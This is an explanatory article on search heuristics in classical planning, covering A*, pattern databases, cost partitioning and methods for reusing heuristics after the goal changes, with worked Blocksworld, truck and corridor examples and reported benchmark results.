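# Search heuristics when the goal changes: pattern databases, heuristic generators and learned heuristics in classical planning

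## Planning problems, A* search and the two places where the goal enters

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal, when each action has exactly one outcome. Examples include solving sliding-tile puzzles and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Even modest problems can have millions of possible situations, so most planners guide a step-by-step search with a heuristic, a function that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a given situation. A good heuristic lets the search examine only a small fraction of the situations, while a bad one can leave it running until memory is full.

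A heuristic estimates the distance to a particular goal, so one that took days to compute may be useless when the goal changes. Some researchers reuse what they can of the old heuristic, some write programs that derive a new one from each problem statement, and others train neural networks that take the goal as an input. They all use the same formal definition of a planning problem and, for the most part, search algorithms based on A* (pronounced "A star").

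### A planning problem with three blocks

Blocksworld, the field's standard toy domain, has a table, some blocks and a single robot arm. In the usual encoding, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reprints, the arm can pick up a clear block from the table, unstack a clear block from another block, put the block it holds down on the table, or stack it on a clear block. It can hold only one block at a time. Planners read such rules in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems.

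A state is a set of atoms, simple facts that hold at that moment. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, use the example of a three-block tower with b3 on top, b2 in the middle and b1 on the table. With one more atom for the empty arm, the initial state is

s₀ = {on(b3, b2), on(b2, b1), ontable(b1), clear(b3), arm-empty}

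and any atom missing from the set is false.

Actions come from action schemas, which are templates with variables for objects. In *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025), the schema unstack(x, y) has the preconditions on(x, y), clear(x) and arm-empty. Its effects delete those three atoms and add holding(x) and clear(y). Substituting b3 for x and b2 for y gives unstack(b3, b2), the only action that applies in s₀. Applying it produces the state {on(b2, b1), ontable(b1), clear(b2), holding(b3)}.

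The goal is a set of atoms too. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) defines a goal state as any state that contains all the goal atoms, so a goal usually describes many states. Three blocks and one arm allow 22 states, and four of them satisfy the goal {on(b1, b2)}: b3 may be on the table, on top of b1, underneath b2 or in the gripper. The lowest-cost plan from s₀ has six actions, each with a cost of 1. The arm takes b3 off and puts it down, does the same with b2, then picks up b1 and stacks it on b2.

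The predicates (such as on and clear) and the four action schemas make up the planning domain. The objects, the initial state and the goal make up an instance. A new goal therefore means a new instance in the same domain, and the planner's information about what each action does still applies.

A problem with three blocks can be solved without a heuristic, but ten blocks already allow more than 100 million states. Finding some plan stays easy, since the arm can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan is harder. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that it is NP-hard, which means no known fast method works in every case.

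### A* and its relatives

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, designed A* for graphs that are too large to write out, so that a program has to generate them as it goes. In planning, the nodes of the graph are states and the arcs are actions. A* keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet followed up, and repeats three steps:

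1. Select the open state with the smallest value of f.
2. If that state satisfies the goal, stop and return the path to it.
3. Otherwise close it, generate all its successors, compute f for each and put the new ones on the list. A closed state goes back on the list if the search has now found a cheaper way to it.

The value that decides the order is

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path to s found so far and h(s) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from s to the goal. (The literature also uses a bare g for the goal, as in h(s, g), and the two have nothing to do with each other.) Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's own example is a road map. The straight-line distance from a city to the destination is easy to compute, and no road can be shorter.

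The perfect heuristic, h*, gives the true cost of the cheapest path from each state to the goal. A heuristic h is admissible if it never overestimates this cost, so that h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a cheapest path. To see why, suppose A* were about to stop at a goal state it had reached by a path that was not the cheapest. Some state on a cheapest path would still be on the open list, with a correct g and an h that does not overestimate, so its f could be no higher than the optimal cost. A* would have selected that state first. In the 1968 paper, "admissible" described an algorithm with this guarantee, but the word now describes the heuristic.

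Consistency is a stricter condition. It requires that h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′) whenever an action of cost c(s, s′) leads from s to s′, so one step never lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give an example that violates this condition, in which the start has an estimate of 8 and a node only 6 units away has an estimate of 1. If the first estimate is right, the second is needlessly low and steers the search toward that node. A consistent heuristic that is zero at the goal is also admissible, and A* never has to reopen a closed state when using it. Without consistency, A* may have to expand the same state again, as Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) point out in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**.

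Neither property makes a heuristic good. Setting h(s) = 0 everywhere satisfies both and gives no guidance whatever.

Many planners give up some plan quality for speed by changing the formula for f:

| Algorithm | f(s) | Cost of the plan if h is admissible |
|---|---|---|
| A* | g(s) + h(s) | optimal |
| Weighted A*, with w above 1 | g(s) + w·h(s) | at most w times the optimum |
| Greedy best-first search | h(s) | no bound |

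Bonet and Geffner set w to 5 in their planner HSP2 and saw little difference for values between 2 and 10. Their heuristic was inadmissible, so the bound in the table did not apply. Agostinelli (2026), in *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*, adjusts the same balance by multiplying g by a number below 1. If that number is zero, the search becomes greedy best-first search. The larger the weight on h relative to g, the more the search depends on h and the less g can correct a misleading estimate.

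Researchers compare heuristics mainly by expansions and coverage. An expansion is the generation of all successors of one state, step 3 in the list above. Counting expansions makes results independent of the computer, but it leaves out the time taken to compute the heuristic. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Aichmüller and colleagues report that weighted A* averaged 207 expansions with their learned heuristic and 3,298 with an earlier one, while the average times were 22.1 and 22.8 seconds. The times come from separate papers and are only roughly comparable, but they show that a search with one sixteenth of the expansions need not be sixteen times faster.

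Coverage is the share or number of test instances that a planner solves within a limit, so a coverage figure means little without that limit. In one set of experiments, Aichmüller and colleagues used 90 test instances per domain and allowed 10,000 expansions or one hour on each, whichever ran out first. Bonet and Geffner allowed ten minutes on a machine with 128 megabytes of memory.

### Where the goal enters

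The A* loop uses the goal twice. Step 1 depends on it because f includes h, which estimates the distance to the goal. Step 2 tests whether the selected state satisfies it. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael included both uses in 1968. They defined a set T of goal nodes, stopped the search when it selected a member of T, and had h estimate the minimum path cost to a member of T. They also broke ties in favor of goal nodes, which applies the same test as step 2. In Agostinelli's software, the two uses are separate pieces of code. A function takes a state and a goal and returns whether the problem is solved, and a neural network takes the same inputs and estimates the distance to the goal.

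The goal test checks whether the goal atoms are a subset of the state's atoms, so a new goal only requires replacing the set of goal atoms.

Updating the heuristic for a new goal can take far more work. Many papers write the heuristic as h(s), with the state as its only argument. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) does this, and lists h as part of the problem instance alongside the start and the goal. This notation causes no trouble while the goal is fixed. But if h is a table of distances to one goal, or a network trained for it, every value h returns depends on that goal, and a new goal may mean recomputing them all. Futuhi and Sturtevant assume a single shared goal for most of their theorems, and when they drop the assumption they note that "changing the goal requires a different heuristic". Bonet and Geffner's heuristic avoids this problem because their program computes each estimate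 from the goal atoms during the search.

The three-block tower shows what happens when the goal test changes but the heuristic does not. Suppose h holds the exact distances to the old goal, on(b1, b2), and the new goal is on(b3, b1). The best plan for the new goal also has six actions, which take the tower apart, then pick up b3 and stack it on b1. After four actions all three blocks are on the table, and the right move is to pick up b3. But the old-goal heuristic gives 3 for the state with b3 in the gripper and 1 for the state with b1 in the gripper, so A* first puts b1 on b2. The goal test fails there, and the search continues and puts b3 on b1. This satisfies the new goal after eight actions, with f = 8 + 0 = 8. The end of the six-action plan has f = 6 + 4 = 10, because the old goal is four actions away, so A* stops before selecting it.

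The eight-action plan is valid because the goal test was correct. However, A* no longer guarantees an optimal plan, since distances to the old goal can overestimate distances to the new one. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that if A* may reopen closed states, the cost of its plan exceeds the optimal cost by at most the largest overestimate along an optimal path. Here that overestimate is 4, so the plan could have had at most ten actions. This bound does not limit the number of expansions. In a problem with millions of states, a search guided toward the old goal may reach its time or memory limit before it returns a plan.

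This matters to AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposed finding the search process inside a trained network and redirecting it toward a chosen target. Rohin Shah objected that in a system running A* "you have to change both the goal specification and the heuristic", and that it was unclear how anyone would change the heuristic.

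### Three kinds of generalization

A heuristic generalizes if it works on problems it was not prepared for. Aichmüller and colleagues distinguish three quite different kinds of generalization.

The least demanding kind of generalization is to new states, where the goal and the state space stay fixed and only the starting point varies. Even this is hard when the space is large. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states, and a network can be trained on only a minute fraction of them. Yu, Kuroiwa and Fukunaga (2023), in *Learning Search-Space Specific Heuristics Using Neural Networks*, train a heuristic on a single instance and reuse it across a domain when all the instances share one search space, as in the 24-puzzle, the 5 × 5 version of the sliding-tile puzzle. Such a heuristic can work for every starting arrangement of the tiles and still be useless for a different target arrangement.

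To generalize to new states and new goals, a heuristic must also work when the goal changes. In Blocksworld, for example, the blocks would stay the same but the towers to build would differ. The heuristic needs to take the goal as an input or account for it in some other way, so h(s) becomes h(s, g). The set of possible states does not change, so a network with a fixed-length input still works.

The most demanding kind adds new problem sizes. More blocks mean more atoms, longer plans and more actions to choose from, and a network with a fixed-length input cannot take the larger problem as input. The largest Blocksworld training instance available to Aichmüller and colleagues had 29 blocks and the largest test instance had 488, while the longest example plans supplied with the benchmark grew from 102 steps to 1,786. Each expansion also takes more computation in larger problems. In Childsnack,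 a domain about making and serving sandwiches, the hardest test instance allows 46,703,541 actions in its initial state, so a conventional A* search would have to generate that many successors before it could expand a second state.

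## Building a heuristic for one goal: pattern databases

A pattern database is a table of exact distances to one goal in a simplified version of a problem. The search looks up the simplified version of each state it reaches and uses the stored distance as h(s). Culberson and Schaeffer (1998), in *Pattern Databases*, introduced the method on the 15-puzzle (the 4 × 4 sliding-tile puzzle) and cut the size of the search about a thousandfold. The method depends completely on the goal because building the table starts there.

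### Building the table

Suppose a truck and package 1 are at A, and package 2 is at C. The only road runs from A through B to C. Package 1 has to reach C and package 2 has to reach A. Loading a package, unloading a package and driving one road segment each have a cost of 1. An optimal plan has a cost of 8: load package 1, drive two segments to C, unload it, load package 2, drive two segments back to A and unload it.

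Pattern databases for planning usually describe states with variables instead of separate atoms. A state variable stands for a group of atoms of which exactly one is true at any time. For example, package 1's location has four possible values (A, B, C or in the truck), and the truck's location has three. With two packages, the whole problem has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. Edelkamp (2001), in *Planning with Pattern Databases*, used a program that finds such groups automatically, which extended the method from puzzles to planning in general. Variables also save memory, because a variable with n values needs n table entries, while n separate atoms would need 2ⁿ (Haslum, Botea and colleagues, 2007, *Domain-Independent Construction of Pattern Database Heuristics for Cost-Optimal Planning*).

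The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a few variables, which together are called the pattern. Here they are the locations of the truck and package 1.
2. Project the problem onto the pattern by deleting all other variables from the states, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions. Package 2 disappears, 12 abstract states remain, and the goal is now just "package 1 at C".
3. Search backward from every abstract state that satisfies this goal. There are three, since the truck may be anywhere, and each gets distance 0. One unload leads to the goal if the truck is at C with package 1 on board, so that state gets distance 1. The search goes on, always taking the lowest cost first, until it has reached every state it can.
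4. Store the distances in an array. If the truck's locations have the numbers 0 to 2 and the package's have 0 to 3, the entry for a state is at position 4 × truck + package.

The finished table looks like this:

| | Package 1 at A | Package 1 at B | Package 1 at C | Package 1 in truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Truck at B | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Truck at C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

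To evaluate a full state, the planner ignores package 2 and reads one entry. The entry for the initial state is 4, which counts one load, two drives and one unload. A second table, for the truck and package 2, gives 6 because the truck has to drive to C before it can load the package.

### Why the estimate is never too high

Haslum and Helmert (2008), in *Abstraction Heuristics for Planning*, prove admissibility for a broad class of simplifications, including projection. Let φ(s) be the projection of a state s, h(s) the stored distance from φ(s) to the projected goal, and h*(s) the cost of a cheapest plan from s. Every action in that plan still applies in the projected problem, because projection only removes preconditions, and each action leads from the projection of one state to the projection of the next. The last state satisfies the full goal, so its projection satisfies the projected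 goal. The plan therefore solves the projected problem at the same cost. Since h(s) is the cost of the cheapest solution to the projected problem, h(s) ≤ h*(s).

The heuristic h is consistent for the same reason. An action of cost c from s to s′ maps to a step of cost c from φ(s) to φ(s′), so h(s) ≤ c + h(s′).

An admissible estimate can be far too low. Haslum, Bonet and Geffner (2005), in *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, describe a tower of blocks in which the goal is to reverse the bottom two. With ten blocks this takes ten moves, since everything above has to come off first. But a table built on the position of the bottom block gives an estimate of 1, because the projection drops the condition that a block must be clear before it can move. The bottom block can then move out from under the other nine. Adding the positions of more blocks to the pattern does not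 help, but adding variables for what lies on top of each of the lower blocks does. The choice of pattern therefore matters as much as the size of the table, and a general planner has to make that choice automatically.

### Combining tables without counting an action twice

A table's size is the product of the number of values each of its variables can take, so one table can cover only a small part of a large problem. Most programs therefore use several. In the truck problem, the two tables give 4 and 6. Both are lower bounds on the true cost of 8, so the larger, 6, is a safe estimate.

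Their sum, 10, overestimates the cost because both tables count the same two drives. The trip from A to C delivers package 1 and also brings the truck to package 2.

Cost partitioning removes the double counting. Before building the tables, the planner divides the cost of each action among them, so that the shares add up to no more than the action's real cost. If all drives cost 0 in package 1's table and keep their full cost in package 2's, the tables give 2 and 6, and the sum is exactly 8. The sum never exceeds the real cost of a lowest-cost plan, because each table's entry is at most the cost of that plan under the table's shares, and these costs add up to no more than the plan's real cost.

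Databases are additive if their values can safely be summed. Edelkamp proved a simpler sufficient condition for this, which is that no action changes variables in more than one pattern. The truck tables fail this test because every drive changes the truck's location, which is in both patterns. Tables for package 1 alone and package 2 alone would pass, but each would give only 2, for a load and an unload, and their sum of 4 is worse than the maximum of the original tables.

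Early work on additive databases charged each action in full to one table. Katz and Domshlak (2008), in *Optimal Additive Composition of Abstraction-based Admissible Heuristics*, allow any division of the costs, and they warn that the quality of a division can vary dramatically from state to state. The truck problem shows this if the truck starts at C instead of A, which leaves the true cost at 8:

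| How the two tables are combined | Truck starts at A | Truck starts at C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, full costs in both | 6 | 6 |
| Sum, full costs in both (unsafe) | 10 | 10 |
| Sum, drives charged to package 2's table | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Sum, drives charged to package 1's table | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Sum, half of each drive charged to each table | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Sum, drives toward C charged to package 1's table and drives toward A to package 2's | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

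Dividing action costs by direction is exact in both cases, but in a larger problem the best division would be too hard to find by inspection. Katz and Domshlak compute it for any given state by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, and prove that this takes polynomial time. The result is never below the maximum of the separate tables, because assigning all the costs to one table is also a permitted division. However, this method solves a linear program for every state evaluated, while a fixed division needs only a few lookups and an addition.

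### The same tables after the goal changes

Now let the goal be package 1 at A and package 2 at C, where they already are. The true cost from the initial state is 0, but the tables built for the earlier goal still give 4 and 6, and the sum with drives counted only in package 2's table is still 8. At the end of the original plan, with package 1 at C and the truck and package 2 at A, that sum is 0. Reaching the new goal from there costs 8, so the old heuristic reverses the distances for these two states.

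The proof of admissibility no longer applies, because it relied on the plan ending in a state that satisfies the projected goal. A plan for the new goal ends with package 1 at A, but the backward search started from states with package 1 at C.

The planner can still use the variables, the projected actions and the numbering of the array, but it has to redo the backward search, which is trivial for 12 entries and takes much longer for hundreds of millions. It may also need different patterns. If the new goal involved only package 2, every state in package 1's table would satisfy the projected goal, and the table would contain only zeros. For this reason, Haslum and colleagues require every pattern to include at least one variable that appears in the goal.

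### Results on the 15-puzzle, Rubik's Cube and the 24-puzzle

The 15-puzzle has about 10¹³ reachable states. Before pattern databases, the standard heuristic was Manhattan distance, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its goal position, without accounting for tiles blocking one another. Culberson and Schaeffer built two pattern databases, which are tables that each cover seven tiles and the empty square. Each table had 518,918,400 one-byte entries and took less than an hour to compute on a machine with 128 processors.

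They searched with IDA*, a relative of A* that saves memory by repeating a depth-first search with a rising limit on f. Like most of the puzzle literature, they counted the nodes the search generated, not the states it expanded. On 100 standard test positions, the search generated 36.3 billion nodes with Manhattan distance alone. Adding one table reduced this to 105 million, and adding the other instead reduced it to 83 million. The two tables together would have taken up nearly all the machine's memory, so Culberson and Schaeffer loaded half of each, and the total fell to 35 million. This was 1,038 times fewer nodes than with Manhattan distance alone, but the program ran only about 6 times faster because it looked up as many as 26 reflected versions of each position. With fewer lookups, it generated more nodes but ran 12 times faster.

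*Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) used the same approach to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. One table covered the eight corner pieces and had 88,179,840 entries. Two more each covered six edge pieces and had 42,577,920 entries. All three fit into 82 megabytes and took about an hour to build. Every twist moves four corner pieces and four edge pieces, so Korf could not add the three values and took their maximum instead. The average estimate was 8.9 moves, compared with 5.5 for a version of Manhattan distance.

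That difference of about three moves was decisive. Korf estimated that a search using the simpler heuristic would take more than 250 years for a cube 18 moves from the goal. With the tables, the program solved ten random cubes, six of them at that distance. The hardest took just over a trillion nodes, or about 17 days at the program's speed of 700,000 nodes per second.

Korf and Felner (2002), in *Disjoint pattern database heuristics*, made it possible to add values from several tables on the sliding-tile puzzles. Each table counts only the moves of the tiles in its own pattern, and every move slides exactly one tile, so no move is counted twice. Manhattan distance is the extreme case, with one tile per table, and larger groups can only improve on it. Felner, Korf and Hanan (2004), in *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, report that search with Manhattan distance averaged 401,189,630 nodes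 and 53 seconds over 1,000 random 15-puzzle instances. With the tiles split into groups of seven and eight, and 576 megabytes of tables, search averaged 36,710 nodes and 28 milliseconds.

On the 24-puzzle, which has about 10²⁵ states, an ordinary pattern database is close to useless. A table for six tiles and the empty square would need more than 2.4 billion entries, and its value would almost always be lower than Manhattan distance. Additive tables for four groups of six tiles took 244 megabytes. Using them on a 500-megahertz PC, IDA* found optimal solutions of 95 to 114 moves for ten random instances, in times ranging from 24 minutes to 44 days.

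| Puzzle and source | Tables | Memory | Mean nodes generated per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle, Culberson and Schaeffer | half of each of two tables, maximum | about 520 MB | 350 thousand |
| 15-puzzle, Felner and colleagues | groups of 7 and 8 tiles, sum | 576 MB | 37 thousand |
| Rubik's Cube, Korf | one corner and two edge tables, maximum | 82 MB | 353 billion |
| 24-puzzle, Felner and colleagues | four groups of 6 tiles, sum | 244 MB | 391 billion |

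The two 15-puzzle rows use different test instances, so only the rough size of the gap between them means anything.

Felner and colleagues also tried choosing the best grouping of tiles separately for each state, using small tables for pairs and triples. On the 24-puzzle, this generated fewer nodes than the fixed groups in nine of the ten instances, but it also took longer in nine of the ten. The search processed 185,000 nodes per second, compared with 1,306,000 with the fixed groups. Pattern databases are appealing largely because a lookup takes almost no time, and a more accurate estimate can easily make the search take longer overall if it is slow to compute.

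Korf conjectured that the number of nodes IDA* generates is roughly the number of states in the problem divided by the number of table entries, so doubling the memory would halve the search. For Rubik's Cube, this predicts 250 billion nodes, but the average was 353 billion. Haslum and Helmert summarize later tests as showing that the relation holds on average, with large variation between tables and between instances.

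Dividing the same memory among several tables can also reduce the search. *Multiple Pattern Databases* (Holte, Newton and colleagues, 2004) compared one large table with several smaller ones of the same total size, on cubes 12 moves from the goal. A single table with 106 million entries led to 61.5 million nodes, while taking the maximum of six tables, each with a sixth of the entries, led to 2.6 million. States whose estimates are much too low add the most to the search, because it cannot prune them and must also generate their successors. A state is less likely to get a very low value from all six tables than from one.

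### When the build time pays off

If a table takes time B to build and reduces the average search time from t₀ to t₁, it recovers its build time after B / (t₀ − t₁) instances. Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube took an hour to build and avoided a search that would have taken centuries, so they saved time on the first cube. Even if every hard cube had come with its own goal, rebuilding the tables each time would have been worthwhile, since an extra hour matters little in a search that takes days. For the 15-puzzle, Manhattan distance already solves an average instance in 53 seconds, so a table that took an hour to build would recover that hour only at the 68th instance, and all 68 would need the same goal.

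Puzzle researchers usually test many scrambled starts against one standard solved position, so they can reuse the same table. Korf states, as do Felner and colleagues, that a table has to be computed once for each goal and that this work can be spread over all instances with that goal. Culberson and Schaeffer call each search's share of the work negligible for the puzzles they considered. They expected less from the method on the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because each new set of cities is a different search space.

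A domain-independent planner is usually closer to the traveling salesman case. It receives one instance, with its own objects and goal, and has to solve it without help from an expert. Edelkamp's tables could be reused for other initial states with the same goal, but the reported running times include the time to build them. Even with that time counted, the planner was competitive on Blocksworld with the best optimal planners of the time, which could solve problems with 12 or 13 blocks.

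In experiments by Haslum and colleagues, whose planner also chose its own patterns for each instance, constructing the pattern databases often took nearly all the time. On one problem, construction took 295.9 of 297.2 seconds, and the search expanded only 9,614 states. On a harder problem, where the search expanded more than three million states, construction took 336.6 of 768.2 seconds. Haslum and colleagues note that improving the patterns often takes more effort than it saves well before the memory is full, and they suggest stopping early. A puzzle researcher would have good reason to continue if the same databases could be reused for thousands of start states with the same goal.

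## Reusing a heuristic after the goal has changed

An old-goal heuristic is one computed for an earlier goal and still used after the goal has changed. It can lead a search far in the wrong direction. However, its values are still true distances to the old goal, and in some problems a small correction turns them into valid estimates for the new one.

### An old heuristic in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 100, and each step to a neighboring cell costs 1. The start is cell 50. The old goal was cell 100, so the stored heuristic is h(s) = 100 − s, which was perfect for that goal. The new goal is cell 40, ten steps to the left of the start.

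A* first searches to the right because each step from cell 50 to cell 100 raises g by 1 and lowers h by 1, which keeps f at 50. Cell 49, the first on the left, has f = 1 + 51 = 52. A* therefore expands every cell from 50 to 100 before cell 49, then continues left until it selects cell 40, where f = 10 + 60 = 70. In total it expands 61 cells, counting the goal. Blind search, with h = 0, spreads evenly in both directions and expands 20 or 21 cells, depending on whether it selects cell 40 or cell 60 first. With the correct heuristic, A* expands only the 11 cells on the path.

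The old heuristic is worse than no heuristic, and A* expands more cells unnecessarily the farther away the old goal is. If the corridor ran to cell 1,000 and the old goal were there, A* would expand 961 cells to find a goal ten steps away.

A* eventually reaches the goal because the cells it passed over stay on the open list. A program that keeps no open list and always steps to the neighbor with the lowest h walks to cell 100 and stays at that end of the corridor. It never reaches the goal, even though its goal test is correct.

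### When A* still returns an optimal plan

The search found a shortest path to cell 40, although the old heuristic overestimates the distance from cell 40 by 60. The bound that Futuhi and Sturtevant proved for inadmissible heuristics would have allowed a path up to 60 steps longer than the shortest. The path was still optimal because the corridor's heuristic is consistent. The consistency condition, h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′), compares two neighboring states and does not depend on the goal, so it still holds when the goal changes.

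Goldberg and Harrelson (2005), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, set out the standard argument for why this is enough. Define the reduced cost of a step as

c′(s, s′) = c(s, s′) − h(s) + h(s′)

If h is consistent, no reduced cost is negative. Along any path from a start x to a state t, the intermediate values of h cancel, so the reduced costs add up to the path's original cost plus h(t) − h(x). This shift is the same for every path from x to t, so the lowest-cost path stays the same. A* with h behaves like Dijkstra's algorithm, a blind search that always expands the lowest-cost unexpanded state reached so far, run on the reduced costs. Dijkstra's algorithm finds an optimal path to any state t as long as no cost is negative. A consistent heuristic for the old goal can therefore waste time, but A* still finds an optimal plan if the new goal is a single state.

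*Generalized Adaptive A\** (Sun, Koenig and Yeoh, 2008) uses a stricter definition of consistency that also requires h to be zero at the goal. Under that definition, a heuristic can become inconsistent when the goal changes. The argument above does not depend on this extra condition.

A* with the old heuristic is guaranteed to return an optimal plan only when the new goal has a single goal state. Suppose a corridor has cells 0 to 10, the start is cell 1, and h is the distance to the old goal, cell 10. The new goal is satisfied at either cell 0 or cell 6. Every cell from 1 to 10 has f = 9, while cell 0 has f = 1 + 10 = 11, so A* goes right and returns a plan to cell 6 with a cost of 5, although the plan to cell 0 has a cost of 1. Relative to the start's h-value of 9, the heuristic adds 4 − 9 = −5 to the cost of paths to cell 6 and 10 − 9 = +1 to the cost of paths to cell 0, so the search favours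 cell 6. In general, if A* stops at goal state t and the nearest goal state is t*, the excess cost is at most h(t*) − h(t). Here that bound is 6 and the actual excess is 4.

Reusing the heuristic went wrong in the same way in the three-block tower example, because several states satisfied the new goal. Planning problems usually have several goal states, so planners mostly face the unsafe case. Route finding and most puzzles have a single goal state.

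### Correcting the old values

Consistency also provides a repair. Adding up the condition along a cheapest path from s to a new goal state t gives h(s) ≤ d(s, t) + h(t), where d(s, t) is the true cost of that path. Therefore

d(s, t) ≥ h(s) − h(t)

When h holds exact distances, this is the triangle inequality: a path from s to the old goal through t cannot be shorter than the shortest path from s to the old goal. It holds in any graph, including directed graphs.

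In the long corridor, h(s) − h(40) = (100 − s) − 60 = 40 − s. Subtracting 60 from every value does not change the order in which A* selects cells, so the search would still expand 61 cells. But no distance is negative, so the planner can raise all negative values to zero. Every cell to the right of the goal then has an estimate of 0. The heuristic no longer steers the search from cell 50 away from the goal, but the search is blind.

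If every step has a reverse step of the same cost, the graph is undirected, and the inequality also holds with s and t exchanged. The lower bound becomes

d(s, t) ≥ |h(s) − h(t)|

which in the corridor is |40 − s|, the exact distance.

| Heuristic used to reach cell 40 | Value at cell 50 | Value at cell 60 | Cells expanded, counting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-goal heuristic | 50 | 40 | 61 |
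| None | 0 | 0 | 20 or 21 |
| h(s) − h(40), negative values raised to zero | 0 | 0 | 20 or 21 |
| Absolute difference between h(s) and h(40) | 10 | 20 | 11 |

The result in the last row depends on the old goal being at the end of the corridor, where no two cells are on opposite sides of it. If the old goal had been cell 45, h(50) and h(40) would both be 5, and the estimate for a distance of ten steps would be 0. The absolute difference is exact only when the new goal lies on a shortest path from s to the old goal, or s lies on a shortest path from the new goal to the old goal.

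When many states satisfy the new goal, the planner can compute the bound for each and take the smallest. This is impractical for a full planning problem with millions of goal states, but a pattern database has far fewer abstract goal states. In the truck problem, the table for the truck and package 1 was built for the goal "package 1 at C". The new goal puts package 1 at A and package 2 at C. Three abstract states have package 1 at A, and their old entries are 4, 5 and 6. Every load, unload and drive can be undone at the same cost, so the corrected estimate for a state is the difference between its entry and the nearest of those three numbers.

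For the initial state, which already satisfies the new goal, the corrected estimate is 0. For the state at the end of the old plan, with package 1 at C, the old entry is 0 and the corrected estimate is 4. Package 2's table gives the same two results. The uncorrected tables summed to 8 and 0 for these states, so the correction puts them in the right order. The estimate for the second state is still weak, since the true cost is 8 and a rebuilt table for package 1 would give 6.

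Many planning domains also have actions that no other action can undo. In Sokoban, for instance, a box in a corner stays there. The planner must then use h(s) − h(t), where h(t) is the largest old value among the goal states. In the truck table that value is 6, the largest in the whole table, so every corrected estimate would be zero.

### Moving targets and Adaptive A*

The correction lowers the heuristic least when the goal moves only a little. Because the heuristic is consistent, the amount subtracted, h(t), is at most the distance from the new goal to the old one. In the corridor, that distance was 60, which was more than the heuristic's value. If the goal moves by one cell, the values fall by at most 1.

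Koenig, Likhachev and Sun (2007), in *Speeding up Moving-Target Search*, use this in a problem from video games, where a hunter chases a target through a maze and has to plan a new path whenever the target leaves the old one. They build on Adaptive A*, a method that improves the heuristic from one search to the next. After a search has found the goal at cost g(goal), the program overwrites the heuristic of every state it expanded:

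h(s) := g(goal) − g(s)

This is another use of the triangle inequality, with the start as the reference point. The start is g(s) away from s, so if s were any closer to the goal than g(goal) − g(s), there would be a cheaper path through s. The new values are consistent and never lower than the ones they replace. When the goal moves to t, the program corrects them:

h′(s) := max(H(s, t), h(s) − h(t))

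Here H is a simple heuristic that works for any two states, such as Manhattan distance. Koenig and colleagues prove that h′ is consistent and zero at the new goal. It is also at least as informed as H because it takes the maximum. Correcting every state after every move would be slow, so the faster version keeps a running total of the subtractions and applies it to a state only when a search needs that state's value.

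In 1,000 random mazes of 100 × 100 cells, with the maze known in advance and Manhattan distance as H, the method reduced the average search from 1,978 to 1,182 expansions and from 221 to 143 microseconds. A second set of experiments used mazes the hunter had to discover as it went. Some of these runs set H = 0, so the heuristic came entirely from earlier searches. The program searched either forward from the hunter or backward from the target. In a backward search, the goal is the hunter's cell, which changes as the hunter moves.

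| Search direction and target | Does the search's goal change? | Expansions with A* | Expansions with Adaptive A* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, still target | no | 3,711 | 391 | 89% |
| Forward, moving target | yes | 3,703 | 2,334 | 37% |
| Backward, still target | yes | 4,104 | 3,410 | 17% |
| Backward, moving target | yes | 4,519 | 2,025 | 55% |

Reuse helped in every case, but by far the most when the goal stayed where it was.

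The main alternative at the time, D* Lite, reuses the previous search tree instead of the heuristic. With Manhattan distance and a stationary target, D* Lite took 21 microseconds per search and Adaptive A* took 31. When the target moved, D* Lite had to shift its whole map to keep the root of the tree in place, and it took 848 microseconds per search, compared with 63 for Adaptive A*. Sun, Yeoh and Koenig later developed Fringe-Retrieving A*, which also reuses information from earlier searches and ran up to ten times faster than other incremental methods in known grids with moving targets.

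Stored values can also become wrong when a shortcut opens, even if the goal stays the same. Sun and colleagues correct them by starting at the steps whose cost has fallen and lowering the values around them until h is consistent again. In 300 × 300 mazes with a moving target, where one cell opened and another closed every ten time steps, a backward search with these repairs took 838 microseconds, compared with 1,899 for A*. With a still target and 50 cells opening and 50 closing each time, it took 2,395 microseconds, compared with 1,360 for breadth-first search with no heuristic, because the repairs took more time than the better heuristic saved.

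### Stored distances for any start and any goal

A navigation service cannot count on the next destination being near the last one. Goldberg and Harrelson's solution is to compute distances to a few well-chosen places in advance and use them for every trip. They call these places landmarks. For each landmark L, the program stores the distance from every road junction to L and from L to every junction. Two lower bounds follow for a trip from v to t:

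d(v, t) ≥ d(v, L) − d(t, L)

d(v, t) ≥ d(L, t) − d(L, v)

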